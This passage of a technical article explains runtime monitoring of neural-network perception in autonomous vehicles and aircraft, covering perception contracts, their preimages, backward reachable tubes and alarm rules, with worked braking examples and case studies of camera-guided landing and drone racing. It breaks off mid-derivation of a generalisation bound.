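# Runtime monitoring of learned perception for imminent safety violations, and the preimages it requires

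## What a runtime monitor of learned perception must work out

Runtime monitoring of learned perception checks, while a car, aircraft or robot operates, whether the trained networks that interpret its sensor data are leading it into danger. It belongs to the wider field of runtime verification, which *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) defines as extracting information from a running system and using it to detect behaviour that satisfies or violates a given property. Engineers monitor perception during operation because they cannot establish before deployment that it will be safe. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) explain in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that most design-time guarantees do not scale to the large networks that robots use for vision, and that a robot will meet conditions its training data did not cover. When a monitor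 raises an alarm, control can pass to a human operator or to a less capable but safe system.

The monitor has to raise the alarm before the danger is unavoidable, which is harder than spotting a bad camera image. It must reason backward from the perception networks' report to the physical situations that could have produced it, and from an accident to the situations that lead to it. Both sets of situations are preimages. The preimage of a set of outputs under a map is the set of all inputs that the map sends into that set. Reasoning backward through perception is hard because trained networks come without a specification of what they should report in a given situation. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls this lack the core technical challenge in showing that camera-guided landing and drone racing are safe.

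### The closed loop

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe a model that fits most systems of this kind. Their example is a car that keeps its lane and follows another car. The state, written x, is the true physical condition of the system: positions, speeds, headings, the distance to the car ahead, the offset from the centre of the lane. The car has no direct access to x. A camera image goes through two networks, YOLO, which finds vehicles, and LaneNet, which finds lane markings, and the result is an observation y: an estimated heading error, an estimated lane offset and an estimated distance to the car ahead. Sensors and networks together make up the perception module h. Fog, rain and poor light change the image, so h depends on the environment e as well as on the state, and y = h(x, e). A controller g turns y into a command u for throttle,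 brake and steering. The dynamics f then carry the state forward by one time step. Put together, this gives

x(t+1) = f(x(t), g(h(x(t), e))).

In this closed loop, each estimate affects the next state, and the next state determines the next image, so errors can build on one another. If the network estimates the lane offset wrongly, the car steers toward the edge of the lane, where the camera has a different view that the network may interpret more or less accurately.

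The unsafe set U contains the states that violate the safety requirement. For the car-following system, these are the states in which the lane offset reaches half the lane width or the distance to the car ahead shrinks to one vehicle length. A system outside U may still be about to enter it, like a car five metres from a wall at motorway speed. Control engineers therefore look for an invariant set R that contains only safe states and where, for every x in R, there is a command u for which f(x, u) is also in R. A system that starts in R can stay there forever if the controller picks the right commands.

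Miao and colleagues assume that it does so with a perfect perception module h*, which reports the relevant part of the state exactly. The assumption does not cover the real module h, because the controller may then choose its command for a state the car is not in.

In most applications of runtime verification, the monitor can read the state and check the property directly. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that this is not possible for perception. The system is itself trying to determine, for example, whether a pedestrian stands in the road, and there is no correct answer to compare against at run time, so the monitor has to find errors indirectly.

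### Where monitors look

Most researchers have looked for those indirect signs in and around the network. Two surveys, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) and *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), sort monitors that run alongside an existing network by whether they watch its inputs, its internal activations or its outputs.

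An input monitor checks the image before the network processes it. A common design trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on the same kind of data as the perception network. A large reconstruction error marks an input as out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. A separate team can build such a monitor without changing the perception network. But as Ferreira and colleagues note, two networks trained on the same data may learn different features, so the monitor may flag an image that the perception network handles well, or miss one that it gets wrong.

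Monitors of internal activations avoid this mismatch by checking the perception network's neurons directly. In one method that Cheng and colleagues describe, the designer picks a layer and records which of its neurons are on and off for every image in the data set, as a string of ones and zeros. During operation, the monitor computes the string for the current image and raises an alarm if it differs from every stored string in more than a chosen number of positions. The choice of layer matters a good deal, but Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed guidance on it. Different layers and methods do best on different data sets.

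The simplest output monitors use the network's confidence score, which is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then showed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the networks assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1. Other output monitors check for inconsistencies. Rahman and colleagues describe one that tracks detected objects from frame to frame and treats a sudden disappearance as a probable missed detection, and another that transfers each detection from one camera of a stereo pair to the other and checks for disagreement.

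Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. The evidence for individual methods is also weaker than the original papers suggest. Ferreira and colleagues report conflicting experimental results across the field, and their own earlier tests of several published methods gave unsatisfactory results. Better detectors would help, but they would still only detect whether the network is wrong, and its errors are only sometimes dangerous.

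### Errors that matter and errors that do not

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gap with two traffic scenes. In both, a self-driving car's perception system misses another vehicle. In one scene, the car's planned path runs into the missed vehicle. In the other, the path avoids it and the car continues safely. A monitor that detects missed vehicles would treat the two scenes alike. Antonante and colleagues add that perception failures are so frequent that a safety manoeuvre at every one would ruin the car's performance.

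The same holds for assumptions about perception accuracy. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues consider an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the sea floor. Its safety proof assumes, among other things, that the error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays below a bound. The controller does not use that distance when no obstacle is detected, so exceeding the bound then has no effect. Ferreira and colleagues similarly point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. They cite work on an obstacle detector whose errors threatened safety only at certain combinations of speed and distance.

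A seemingly minor error in one module can also cascade into a failure of the whole system, and a monitor of single components can miss it, as Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023) warn in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*. For example, a lane estimate that is off by twenty centimetres would not stand out in any test of the network alone, but it may be enough to send a car off a narrow road if the car is moving fast and already near the edge.

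These cases place conflicting demands on a monitor's design. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) describes the aim as raising safety without lowering availability, the system's ability to carry out its mission. By that standard, an alarm over a harmless error counts against the monitor. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the standard by scoring a driving monitor twice, once against all misperceptions and once against only the hazardous ones, on the ground that a monitor should ideally intervene only when a misperception is hazardous.

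A monitor must also detect errors early enough for the car to avoid a collision. Cheng and colleagues consider a perception module that processes ten frames per second and misses an object from time t onward. If the monitor notices at t + Δ and the car then brakes fully, the car has already travelled for a time Δ, and if Δ is too large, it still hits the object. The largest safe Δ depends on the car's speed and its distance from the object. Both are part of the state, and neither the image nor the network's activations supply them reliably.

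### From an observation back to the states

Suppose the perception module reports y. The states that could lie behind this report form the set

h⁻¹(y) = {x : h(x, e) = y for some environment e under consideration}.

Nobody can compute this set directly for a real camera system, because the map h includes the optics, the weather and the appearance of the scene as well as the networks. Li and colleagues judge the perception pipelines in their two flight systems to be well beyond existing tools for verifying neural networks. The usual workaround is to replace h with something simpler that bounds it.

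A perception contract is such a bound. It maps each state x to a set M(x) of observations, and Li and colleagues require it to satisfy conformance and correctness. Conformance means that M(x) contains whatever the perception module reports in state x, in every environment considered. Correctness means that the closed loop meets its safety requirement whichever observation in M(x) the controller receives. Engineers build contracts from test data, so conformance in practice is a measured frequency somewhat below 100%. Miao and colleagues rely on domain experts to name the environmental conditions that matter, and a contract built for fog and rain does not guarantee conformance in snow.

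A contract takes the true state as its input, and at run time the true state is missing. Miao and colleagues therefore turn the contract around. The preimage of a perception contract maps an observation to all the states that are compatible with it:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

If M conforms, M⁻¹(y) contains every state that could have produced y. Suppose a state x produces y in some environment e, so h(x, e) = y. Because M conforms, h(x, e) is in M(x), so y is in M(x), and x is in M⁻¹(y) by definition. Therefore h⁻¹(y) ⊆ M⁻¹(y), and the computed set contains the true state.

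The true state can fall outside the estimated preimage if conformance fails. Miao and colleagues estimate the preimage from data and traced the scenarios their method could not rescue to true states outside the estimated set. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, also learn the backward map from data, but claim only that their inverse perception contract yields a set that contains the true value with high probability.

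### From a violation back to the states

The other preimage belongs to the motion of the system. Fix the controller and the environment, and write F(x) for the next state, f(x, g(h(x, e))). The states that land in the unsafe set after exactly one step are F⁻¹(U). Taking the preimage again gives the states that land there after exactly two steps, and so on. The states from which the system is in U after a stated number of steps form the backward reachable set. The backward reachable tube collects the states from which it enters U at any time up to that number, and it follows from a short recursion:

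B(0) = U, and B(k+1) = U ∪ F⁻¹(B(k)).

Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016) show in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems* that a trajectory may pass through the target but be outside it when the horizon ends, so that its starting point is in the reachable tube but not in the reachable set. A safety monitor needs the tube, because a car that swings into the oncoming lane for one second and returns has still violated its safety requirement.

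Hamilton-Jacobi reachability works in continuous time and computes these sets by solving a partial differential equation. A standard example involves a pair of aircraft. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines the unsafe set as all positions in which the two are within five miles of each other horizontally. One aircraft steers away, and the calculation treats the other as an adversary that steers toward it. Bansal and colleagues use the term "effective unsafe set" for the states from which the adversary can force a loss of separation despite the best evasive control. In practice this set replaces the original one, because aircraft in it may still be more than five miles apart, but the evading aircraft can no longer guarantee that separation. The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of state variables.

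### The alarm rule

Joined together, the two preimages give a rule. On receiving y, the monitor raises an alarm if

M⁻¹(y) ∩ B ≠ ∅,

that is, if at least one state compatible with the observation lies in the backward reachable tube of the unsafe set. The test that Miao and colleagues propose has the same shape: when no state in M⁻¹(y) threatens the invariant set, the controller can carry on. Large perception errors pass without an alarm as long as every compatible state is harmless. Small ones trigger it near the edge of the tube.

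Neither set is usually available exactly, and the rule's guarantee depends on whether the approximation is outer or inner. An outer approximation contains the true set. If the monitor uses an outer approximation of the tube and a contract that conforms, it raises an alarm whenever the true state is in the tube, because that state is in both the approximation and M⁻¹(y), so the two sets intersect. An inner approximation lies within the true set, so a monitor that uses one for the tube can miss a dangerous state in the part left out. But when all of M⁻¹(y) lies inside an inner approximation of the tube, the alarm is certainly justified.

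Outer approximation causes false alarms. The two sets may intersect at a state that the system is not in, or at one that belongs only to the approximation. In the extreme case, a contract that permits every observation in every state conforms perfectly, but its preimage is the whole state space, so the alarm never stops. Li and colleagues describe an equivalent problem at the design stage, where enlarging M makes conformance arbitrarily good but leaves a contract that may prove nothing about the system. A monitor can regain some precision by propagating the set of previously possible states through the dynamics and keeping only those that agree with the new observation. This helps only to the extent that the model of the dynamics is accurate.

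### Two tubes and the room between them

So far "the states that lead to a violation" has been ambiguous. It depends on who is steering.

Gupta and colleagues compute the tube under the vision-based controller that the aircraft in their study actually uses. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) has the same definition: all starting states that ultimately reach an unsafe state under that controller. From any state in this tube, a violation follows if nothing changes. In *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), by contrast, the tube contains the states from which the system will enter the failure set under a worst-case disturbance whatever control it applies. From those states the violation can no longer be avoided. Written side by side, without disturbances and for the same horizon, the two are

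B_now = {x : the present controller takes the system from x into U},

B_best = {x : every possible control takes the system from x into U}.

Chen and colleagues call B_best the minimal tube because a controller trying to avoid U makes it as small as possible. Their maximal tube contains the states from which some control reaches the target. It is meant for goals and would be a bad basis for alarms, because almost any moving car can be made to crash.

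The present controller is one of the possible controls, so B_best lies inside B_now. No correction is needed within the horizon while the system is outside B_now, and none can work once it is inside B_best, so a monitor has to raise its alarm while the system is in B_now but still outside B_best. With an unlimited horizon, the states outside B_best form the largest safe control invariant set, as *Recurrent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes.

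Computing the tube B_best requires knowing the dynamics, the available commands and the disturbances, but nothing about perception. Computing B_now requires knowing every mistake the networks make, and those mistakes depend on the environment. Gupta and colleagues had to compute separate tubes for different runways, times of day and cloud conditions, because the same position on a runway gives a different image in each. A monitor based on B_now therefore needs either knowledge of the environment or the union of the tubes over all environments considered, which may be large.

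A monitor based on B_best alone would sound its alarm only when nothing can be done. The workable compromise is to look one step ahead and sound the alarm if a compatible state lies in B_best or if the present command could carry it there before the next decision. The states added by the second condition are the last ones in which replacing the command still helps.

A state outside B_best has a safe command, but the monitor can only narrow the state to a set of possibilities, and the safe command for one may be the wrong one for another. This can happen, for example, when an obstacle could be slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The problem does not arise when braking in a straight line, since full braking is the best command at every distance.

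### A car approaching an obstacle

For example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 6 m/s² and has no room to swerve. Stopping takes v²/2a = 400/12 = 33.3 m, so at this speed B_best contains all distances below 33.3 m. The controller decides every 0.1 s, during which the car covers 2 m. If the car is 35 m away and does not brake now, it will be 33 m away at the next decision, which is too late. The alarm threshold is therefore a true distance of 33.3 + 2 = 35.3 m.

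Now suppose the perception module can report anything between 0.9 and 1.3 times the true distance d. The contract is M(d) = [0.9d, 1.3d], and the preimage of a reading y is M⁻¹(y) = [y/1.3, y/0.9]. A reading of 45 m is therefore compatible with true distances from 34.6 m to 50 m. The lower end is below the 35.3 m threshold, so the monitor must raise an alarm, even though the reading is almost 10 m above the threshold.

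The alarm still comes in time. The car needs 33.3 m to stop under full braking, and the true distance is between 34.6 m and 50 m, so it stops with at least 1.3 m to spare. If the monitor had waited for one more reading, the true distance might have been 32.6 m, which is too short.

The other tube, B_now, depends on the controller. Suppose the controller brakes fully as soon as the reported distance falls to 35.3 m, which would be exactly right with perfect perception. If fog makes every reading 1.3 times too high, braking starts at a true distance of 27.2 m at best, and the car hits the obstacle at 8.6 m/s or more. With an unlimited horizon, B_now in that fog contains every distance from which the car approaches at 20 m/s, and the room for correction is every distance from 33.3 m outward. If the readings are instead 0.9 times the true distance, the same controller brakes at around 39 m and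 the car stops in time, so B_now shrinks to B_best and leaves no room for correction.

The contract also determines how early false alarms can come. The monitor raises an alarm at any reading up to 45.9 m, which is 1.3 times the threshold. If readings run low, at 0.9 times the true distance, the alarm can come at 51 m, about 0.8 seconds earlier than necessary, which seems tolerable. With a looser contract, which allows readings from 0.8 to 1.5 times the true distance, the alarm can come at 66 m. In dense traffic, braking hard at that distance would be a nuisance and perhaps a hazard.

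A contract that is too tight does more harm. Suppose the engineers had tested only in clear weather and settled on factors of 0.9 to 1.1. The monitor would then not trigger braking until the reading fell to 38.9 m. In the fog, that reading corresponds to a true distance of 29.9 m, and a car that starts braking there hits the obstacle at 6.4 m/s. The braking distance follows from elementary mechanics, but the factors 0.9 and 1.3 have to come from measurements of the perception module in the conditions where the car will drive.

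## Aircraft landing and drone racing: bounding perception errors before deployment

Engineers can measure bounds such as 0.9 and 1.3 times the true distance before they deploy a vehicle. They know the true state in a simulator, so they can compare it with the perception module's output and then check whether the controller can handle every error within those bounds. Perception contracts combine these two steps. The name comes from software engineering, where a contract is a commitment that a program's output will fall within a specified range for a given input, as Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* explains.

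### Origins in lane keeping

The approach grew out of work on lane keeping. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), studied a simulated electric vehicle that drives at 2.8 m/s in a lane four metres wide. The controller turns LaneNet's estimates of lane offset and heading error into a steering angle. The researchers started from an invariant set R for a car with perfect perception and worked out how wrong the reports could be before the car left it. In that setting, the two conditions on a contract M become:

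- conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and every environment e considered;
- correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every x in R and every y in M(x).

Conformance and correctness together keep the closed loop safe, by induction over time steps. Suppose the state x(t) is in R. Conformance ensures that the report y = h(x(t), e) lies in M(x(t)). Correctness ensures that, for any report in M(x(t)), the controller issues a command that keeps the next state in R. So x(t+1) is in R, and the same argument applies at the next step. A car that starts in R therefore stays in R, which contains no unsafe states.

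To build M, Hsieh and colleagues divided the states into 40 to 160 cells by offset and heading. In each cell, they used a linear regression on sample images to estimate LaneNet's average report for a given true position, and made this the centre of M(x) to account for any systematic bias in the network. An optimiser then searched for the report closest to that centre that would make the controller steer the car out of R, and the researchers set the radius of M(x) just below that distance. Their contract is therefore correct by construction, so they only had to measure conformance. They did this on at least 300 images per cell, with roads of two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. With the finest division, conformance exceeded 90% in several cells.

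Conformance was among the lowest, close to zero, in the safest states, when the car was centred and aligned with the lane. This happened because R required that the car's tracking error, a combination of offset and heading error, never grow. When that error is almost zero, any misestimate makes it grow, so the permitted radius shrinks towards zero. Hsieh and colleagues then tried a looser requirement, a fixed upper limit on the tracking error. The low-conformance cells in the middle disappeared, but those in which the car was far from the centre and pointing outward remained. Low conformance can therefore result from an overly strict requirement as well as from the network.

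*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "perception contract" and replaced the balls with decision trees. The method alternates between two programs, a learner and a solver. The learner proposes a tree that accepts the safe pairs of true and reported values in the training data. The solver then searches for a pair that the tree accepts but that would let the car violate its invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair to its data as a counterexample and proposes a new tree.

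One of the resulting trees covers a car that is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and already pointing back toward it. If the combined error in offset and heading is small, the tree limits the heading error on one side only, to 0.132 radians, or about 7.6 degrees. Errors on that side steer the car away from the centre, whereas errors on the other side steer it toward the centre more sharply, which the invariant allows. A single bound on the size of the error would restrict both directions equally. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, consider such uniform bounds workable in fairly stationary environments but too restrictive when conditions vary more.

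In a direct comparison on the lane-keeping car, the more flexible trees took over 90 seconds per region to learn, compared with about five for the balls, and the search for a tree failed in a few of the 40 regions. But in regions where some training images led to a violation, the trees covered all of the safe pairs, while the balls covered only about half on average.

### The DaRePC algorithm

The lane-keeping studies involved a car with three state variables on a straight road. The landing and drone-racing studies used an algorithm called DaRePC (data and requirement guided refinement of perception contracts), which was designed to handle six and twelve state variables and also to identify the environments in which the system is safe.

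The method starts with a set of initial states, a range of environments, a conformance target and a safety requirement R(t), the region where the aircraft must be at each time t. It also needs one nominal environment, such as clear daylight, in which at least one initial state leads to a safe run.

The algorithm first learns a contract. It draws random pairs of states and environments, renders the images and runs the actual perception code on them. Ordinary regression gives a centre M_c(x), the typical report in state x. Quantile regression, which fits a curve that a chosen fraction of the data points lie below, then gives a radius M_r(x) large enough to cover the target fraction of the reports. The contract is

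M(x) = {y : |y − M_c(x)| ≤ M_r(x)}.

Here the data determine the radius, whereas Hsieh and colleagues derived it from the safety requirement in their lane-keeping work. DaRePC therefore has to check correctness separately.

To do this, the algorithm computes forward reachable sets. The set for each time t is an outer approximation of all states the aircraft could be in if the controller may receive any observation in M(x) at every step. The algorithm then compares these sets with R(t). If the reachable set stays inside R(t) throughout, the contract is correct, and the algorithm returns it with the range of environments it covers. If the reachable set lies completely outside R(t) at some time, every run from those initial states violates the requirement, provided that perception conforms, and the algorithm returns those states as a counterexample.

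If the reachable set is partly inside and partly outside, the result is inconclusive, because the aircraft may really be at risk or the sets may be too coarse. DaRePC then splits the initial states into two smaller sets and shrinks the range of environments around the nominal one, discarding conditions in which the reports are far from the truth. It learns a new contract from what is left and checks again.

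The team proved that this loop terminates with one answer or the other if the system satisfies or violates its requirement with some margin. The proof also assumes conformance and requires the contract and the reachable sets to approach the system's actual behaviour as the ranges shrink.

DaRePC also assumes that a set of initial states that has passed would still pass under any contract it learns later, so it does not check the set again. This holds if each new contract lies inside the previous one. In a separate experiment on the landing system, with 80,000 samples and a conformance target of 85%, the contracts after zero, three and six reductions of the environment were nested, and measured conformance rose from 85.9% to 87.5% and then 89.1%. This is encouraging, but it is an observation about one system.

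### From measured to true conformance

Let p̂ be the fraction of samples in which the report falls inside M(x), and p the true probability that it does so for a state and environment drawn in the same way. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far p̂ can overstate p. For n independent samples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Keeping the gap below a chosen ε requires n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) samples. For the landing system, the team chose δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, which requires 6.908/0.0002, or about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000. For the drone, they chose looser values of δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, which require 4.605/0.0008, or about 5,760 samples. The 300 images per cell in the lane-keeping study allow a gap of 0.062 at δ = 0.1. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of state variables or the size of the network, which makes the method usable on realistic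 perception code.

The inequality applies to a contract fixed before the samples were drawn. DaRePC fits the centre and radius to the same samples it then uses to count successes, so the measured fraction may be somewhat too high. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this by measuring on a separate test set.

The probability p also depends on how the samples were drawn. If the real aircraft flies in low sun more often than the simulated one did, its true conformance may be lower, and more samples from the same simulator would not reveal this. The DaRePC paper lists such shifts between test and deployment as a limitation of its method.

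### Landing an aircraft by camera

The landing system guides an aircraft to a runway that lacks an expensive instrument landing system. The six state variables are the aircraft's three position coordinates, yaw, pitch and speed. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The reference path starts 2.3 km from touchdown at a height of 120 metres and descends at three degrees. The safety requirement is that the aircraft stay inside a series of boxes around this path, which get smaller toward the runway. If it leaves them, it must break off the approach.

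The team varied the ambient light and the angle of the sun relative to the runway. They set a conformance target of 90%, so measured conformance had to reach 91% to allow for the one-point gap. After 12 rounds of refinement, DaRePC returned a contract with 92.4% measured conformance and a set of environments for which the reachable sets stayed inside the boxes.

The team then ran 30 simulations with random initial states and environments from the accepted set. All 30 landings met the requirement, although one trajectory left the computed reachable set, which can happen because conformance is below 100%. Of the roughly 30,000 readings in these flights, 98.6% fell inside the contract. Eight of 10 simulations in environments that DaRePC had discarded violated the requirement. The other two could still meet it because the algorithm discards whatever it cannot prove safe.

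The algorithm mostly excluded very dim and very bright ambient light from the accepted set, as expected. It also excluded a region where ambient light was close to normal and the sun was at 0.25 to 0.4 radians (about 14 to 23 degrees), because glare from the low sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its key points. The same sun position was acceptable in much dimmer ambient light because the sun made up for the missing light. An engineer who changed one factor at a time from the nominal setting would probably have rejected both dim light and low sun without noticing that they can offset each other.

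The team also tried a wider set of initial states, with starting heights spread over 40 metres instead of four. This time DaRePC returned a counterexample after splitting the initial states five times and shrinking the environments eight times. All 30 simulations from the states and environments it identified violated the requirement.

### Racing a drone through gates

The drone is a harder case, with a state of 12 variables: position, velocity, three angles and their rates of change. It has to fly through a sequence of gates inside a pipe-shaped region. The perception module estimates position and yaw with a particle filter, which maintains many guesses about the drone's position, moves them forward with a model of the dynamics and keeps those that match the camera image. The team tested the drone's actual perception code in a photorealistic simulation of their laboratory, with varying fog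 and light.

Because this perception module is very sensitive to conditions, the team lowered the conformance target to 70%. After 23 refinements of the environment, DaRePC ended with a small region around clear, bright conditions and a measured conformance of 72.4%. All 20 simulations inside that region stayed within the computed reachable sets and were safe, while 19 of the 20 outside it violated the requirement.

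The particle filter does not fit the definition of a contract neatly, because its output depends on previous images as well as the current one. The same state can therefore produce different outputs depending on how the drone got there. In response, the team sampled along the reference path, which makes the samples more like a real flight but leaves the contract better supported near the path than away from it. Conformance was 93.6% on the states visited in the 20 safe simulations, compared with 72.4% on the training samples.

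### What remains of the safety claim

The induction proof requires every report to lie inside the contract, so a conformance of 70% or 90% does not mean the system is 70% or 90% safe. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading their measurements this way.

A rough calculation shows how little the proof covers. Each simulated landing produced about 1,000 readings. If each reading independently had a 98.6% chance of falling inside the contract, only about one landing in a million would have no readings outside it. Real errors are not independent, since glare in one frame usually persists into the next, so they cluster and more flights have none than this calculation suggests. Still, some 410 readings in the 30 flights fell outside the contract, so the theorem alone cannot explain why all the flights succeeded.

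The likely explanation is that the system has a safety margin. The reachable sets allow for the most damaging report in M(x) at every step, and real errors are rarely that harmful step after step. After one bad reading, the next good one lets the controller correct the course. But nobody has shown how many bad readings in a row the aircraft can recover from, and the contract doesn't limit how wrong a report outside M(x) can be, so a report just outside M(x) and a complete failure to find the runway each count as one exception.

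The simulations provide separate but limited evidence, because they don't rule out failure rates that would be unacceptable in an aircraft. At 95% confidence, 30 successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, and the drone's 20 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

The contracts do support a conditional statement that engineers can test: if the reports stay inside M(x), the system is safe in these environments. The sharp difference between the accepted and discarded environments also suggests that DaRePC draws the boundary in a sensible place. Mitra and colleagues describe this use of contracts as finding a safe operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system can be expected to work safely.

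### Lyapunov perception contracts

The contracts so far keep an aircraft inside a region. They do not require it to return to its path after an error. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, add this requirement by changing the correctness condition. A Lyapunov function V assigns each state a non-negative number that measures how far the system is from where it should be. If V keeps falling, the system converges. In continuous time, with F(x, y) for the rate of change of the state when the controller receives y, the new condition is

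∇V(x) · F(x, y) ≤ −W(x) for every y in M(x),

where W(x) is positive and x is any state outside a target set. The left side is the rate at which V changes, so V must fall whichever permitted report the controller receives. Conformance keeps its old meaning, and if both conditions hold, the real system converges to the target set.

Li and colleagues applied the idea to another version of the landing system, in which the camera supplies only the position and onboard sensors such as gyroscopes measure the orientation. V is half the squared position error plus terms for the orientation error, and the target set contains the states with V ≤ 6.48. When the orientation error is zero, this means a position error of at most 3.6 metres. The algorithm divides the region of interest into a fine grid and uses CROWN, a tool that calculates guaranteed bounds on a function's output, to check that V decreases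 in every cell outside the target set. If the check fails, the algorithm shrinks the range of environments and learns a new contract, much as DaRePC does.

The researchers used rendered images and Google Earth images of Heathrow and O'Hare airports, with varying light and snow. They found contracts and matching environments for both. The Google Earth images bring the test closer to real runways, but light and snow are still two adjustable parameters.

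A single bad reading may push V up, but feedback can correct the occasional error because the good readings that follow bring V down again. The theorem does not cover this case, because it too assumes that every report conforms. Li and colleagues establish conformance with the same sampling procedure and Hoeffding bound as before.

### Why a contract cannot serve as a monitor

As Mitra and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot check the tested contract in flight and raise an alarm whenever a report falls outside M(x), because the true state x is unavailable.

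Using the perception module's reading in place of the true state does not help. For the car approaching an obstacle, the contract was M(d) = [0.9d, 1.3d]. Suppose the true distance is 30 m and the module reports 45 m. This reading violates the contract, since M(30) = [27, 39]. But a monitor that substitutes 45 m for the true distance checks the reading against M(45) = [40.5, 58.5], and it passes. Any other reading y would also pass, because y always lies between 0.9y and 1.3y.

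The check does work where other instruments supply the true state, such as on a test track with accurate position sensors. Astorga and colleagues recommend monitoring contracts in such places. They tested theirs on 800 simulated 20-second drives, and each evaluation took 0.003 seconds on average. They also argue that monitoring a contract reveals more than checking whether the car stays in its invariant set. In one of their examples, LaneNet mistakes a three-lane road for a two-lane one. At low speed the car still stays in its invariant set, so monitoring only the invariant would reveal no problem. The contract also covers other speeds, and it flags the error before someone drives the same road faster.

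On an ordinary flight, a monitor needs the preimage M⁻¹(y) instead. The DaRePC paper identifies computing this preimage as the key challenge in using contracts to detect violations or imminent violations at run time. It also raises the related problem of correcting an imminent violation by changing the control action, but it solves neither problem.

The two flight systems show some of the difficulty. The drone's perception module reports four of the 12 state variables. Unless the contract varies with velocity, a single report could come from a drone hovering in front of a gate or from one about to hit the frame. Other sensors or earlier reports have to narrow down the possible states. For the landing system, the missing variable is speed. Even for the variables that the module does report, finding all of M⁻¹(y) means searching the state space, because it contains every x that satisfies |y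 − M_c(x)| ≤ M_r(x), and the centre M_c(x) and radius M_r(x) both change with x.

A contract that DaRePC has refined is also poorly suited to inversion. The algorithm discards environments where perception is bad because it searches for conditions it can prove safe, but those environments are where a monitor is needed most. If low sun blinds the camera, the monitor may react too late, like the car's monitor with a contract built only from clear weather. A contract for monitoring would have to include the glare and accept a larger radius, even if nobody could prove the landing safe with it. Sun and colleagues avoid the inversion by learning the backward map directly.

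## Quadcopter landing and car following in fog: from a camera reading back to the possible states

To learn the backward map, engineers collect pairs of readings and true values, the same data they would use for a forward contract, and train a network to predict which true values could have produced a given reading. Sun and colleagues did this for a quadcopter landing on a pad. Miao and colleagues did it for a car following another car through fog and rain, and also worked out which of the possible states the controller should act on.

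### Inverse perception contracts

The quadcopter knows its own position, speed and orientation from a motion capture system in the laboratory. It does not know where the landing pad is. Write q for the quadcopter's part of the state and p for the position of the pad, so that x = (q, p), and let y be the pad position that the perception module reports. An inverse perception contract A maps q and y to a set of positions. Its error is the probability that this set misses the pad:

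Pr(p ∉ A(q, y)).

The probability is over the mix of flights and readings that the data come from. Sun and colleagues allow a nonzero error because the same reading in the same flight state can occur with different pad positions.

A network can only output a fixed number of values, so the set needs a simple shape. The team chose an ellipsoid, which takes twelve numbers in three dimensions: three for the centre c and nine for a matrix C that fixes its size and orientation. The set is then

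A(q, y) = {p : ‖C(p − c)‖ ≤ 1}.

Large entries in C mean a small ellipsoid. For a sphere with a radius of 5 cm, C is 20 times the identity matrix if lengths are in metres. For each training example, let s = ‖C(p − c)‖. Then s is 0 if the pad is at the centre of the ellipsoid, 1 if it is on the surface, and more than 1 if it is outside.

Training should make misses rare, but a plain count of misses gives the optimiser nothing to work with, since the count usually stays the same when the ellipsoid moves a little. The team replaced it with a hinge loss,

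ℓ = max{0, (s − 1)/α + 1}.

The hinge loss is zero for a pad well inside the ellipsoid, where s is at most 1 − α. It rises to 1 at the surface and keeps rising outside. Because it is never smaller than the count of misses, a low hinge loss guarantees few misses on the training data. The loss is also positive for pads inside the ellipsoid but close to its surface, which encourages the network to leave a margin.

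The hinge loss alone would favor an ellipsoid the size of the room, so the training objective adds a volume penalty, λ times the average of −log det(CᵀC). The volume of the ellipsoid is proportional to 1/|det C|, so −log det(CᵀC) equals twice the logarithm of the volume, plus a constant. Halving the volume therefore lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the ellipsoid was large or small. The factor λ sets how heavily volume counts against misses, and the designer learns what error rate a given λ produces only after training.

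### What the generalisation bound guarantees

Sun and colleagues prove an upper bound on the true error. Let N be the number of independent training examples, m the number of parameters in the network, and K the fastest rate at which s can change as the parameters change. For any ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²),

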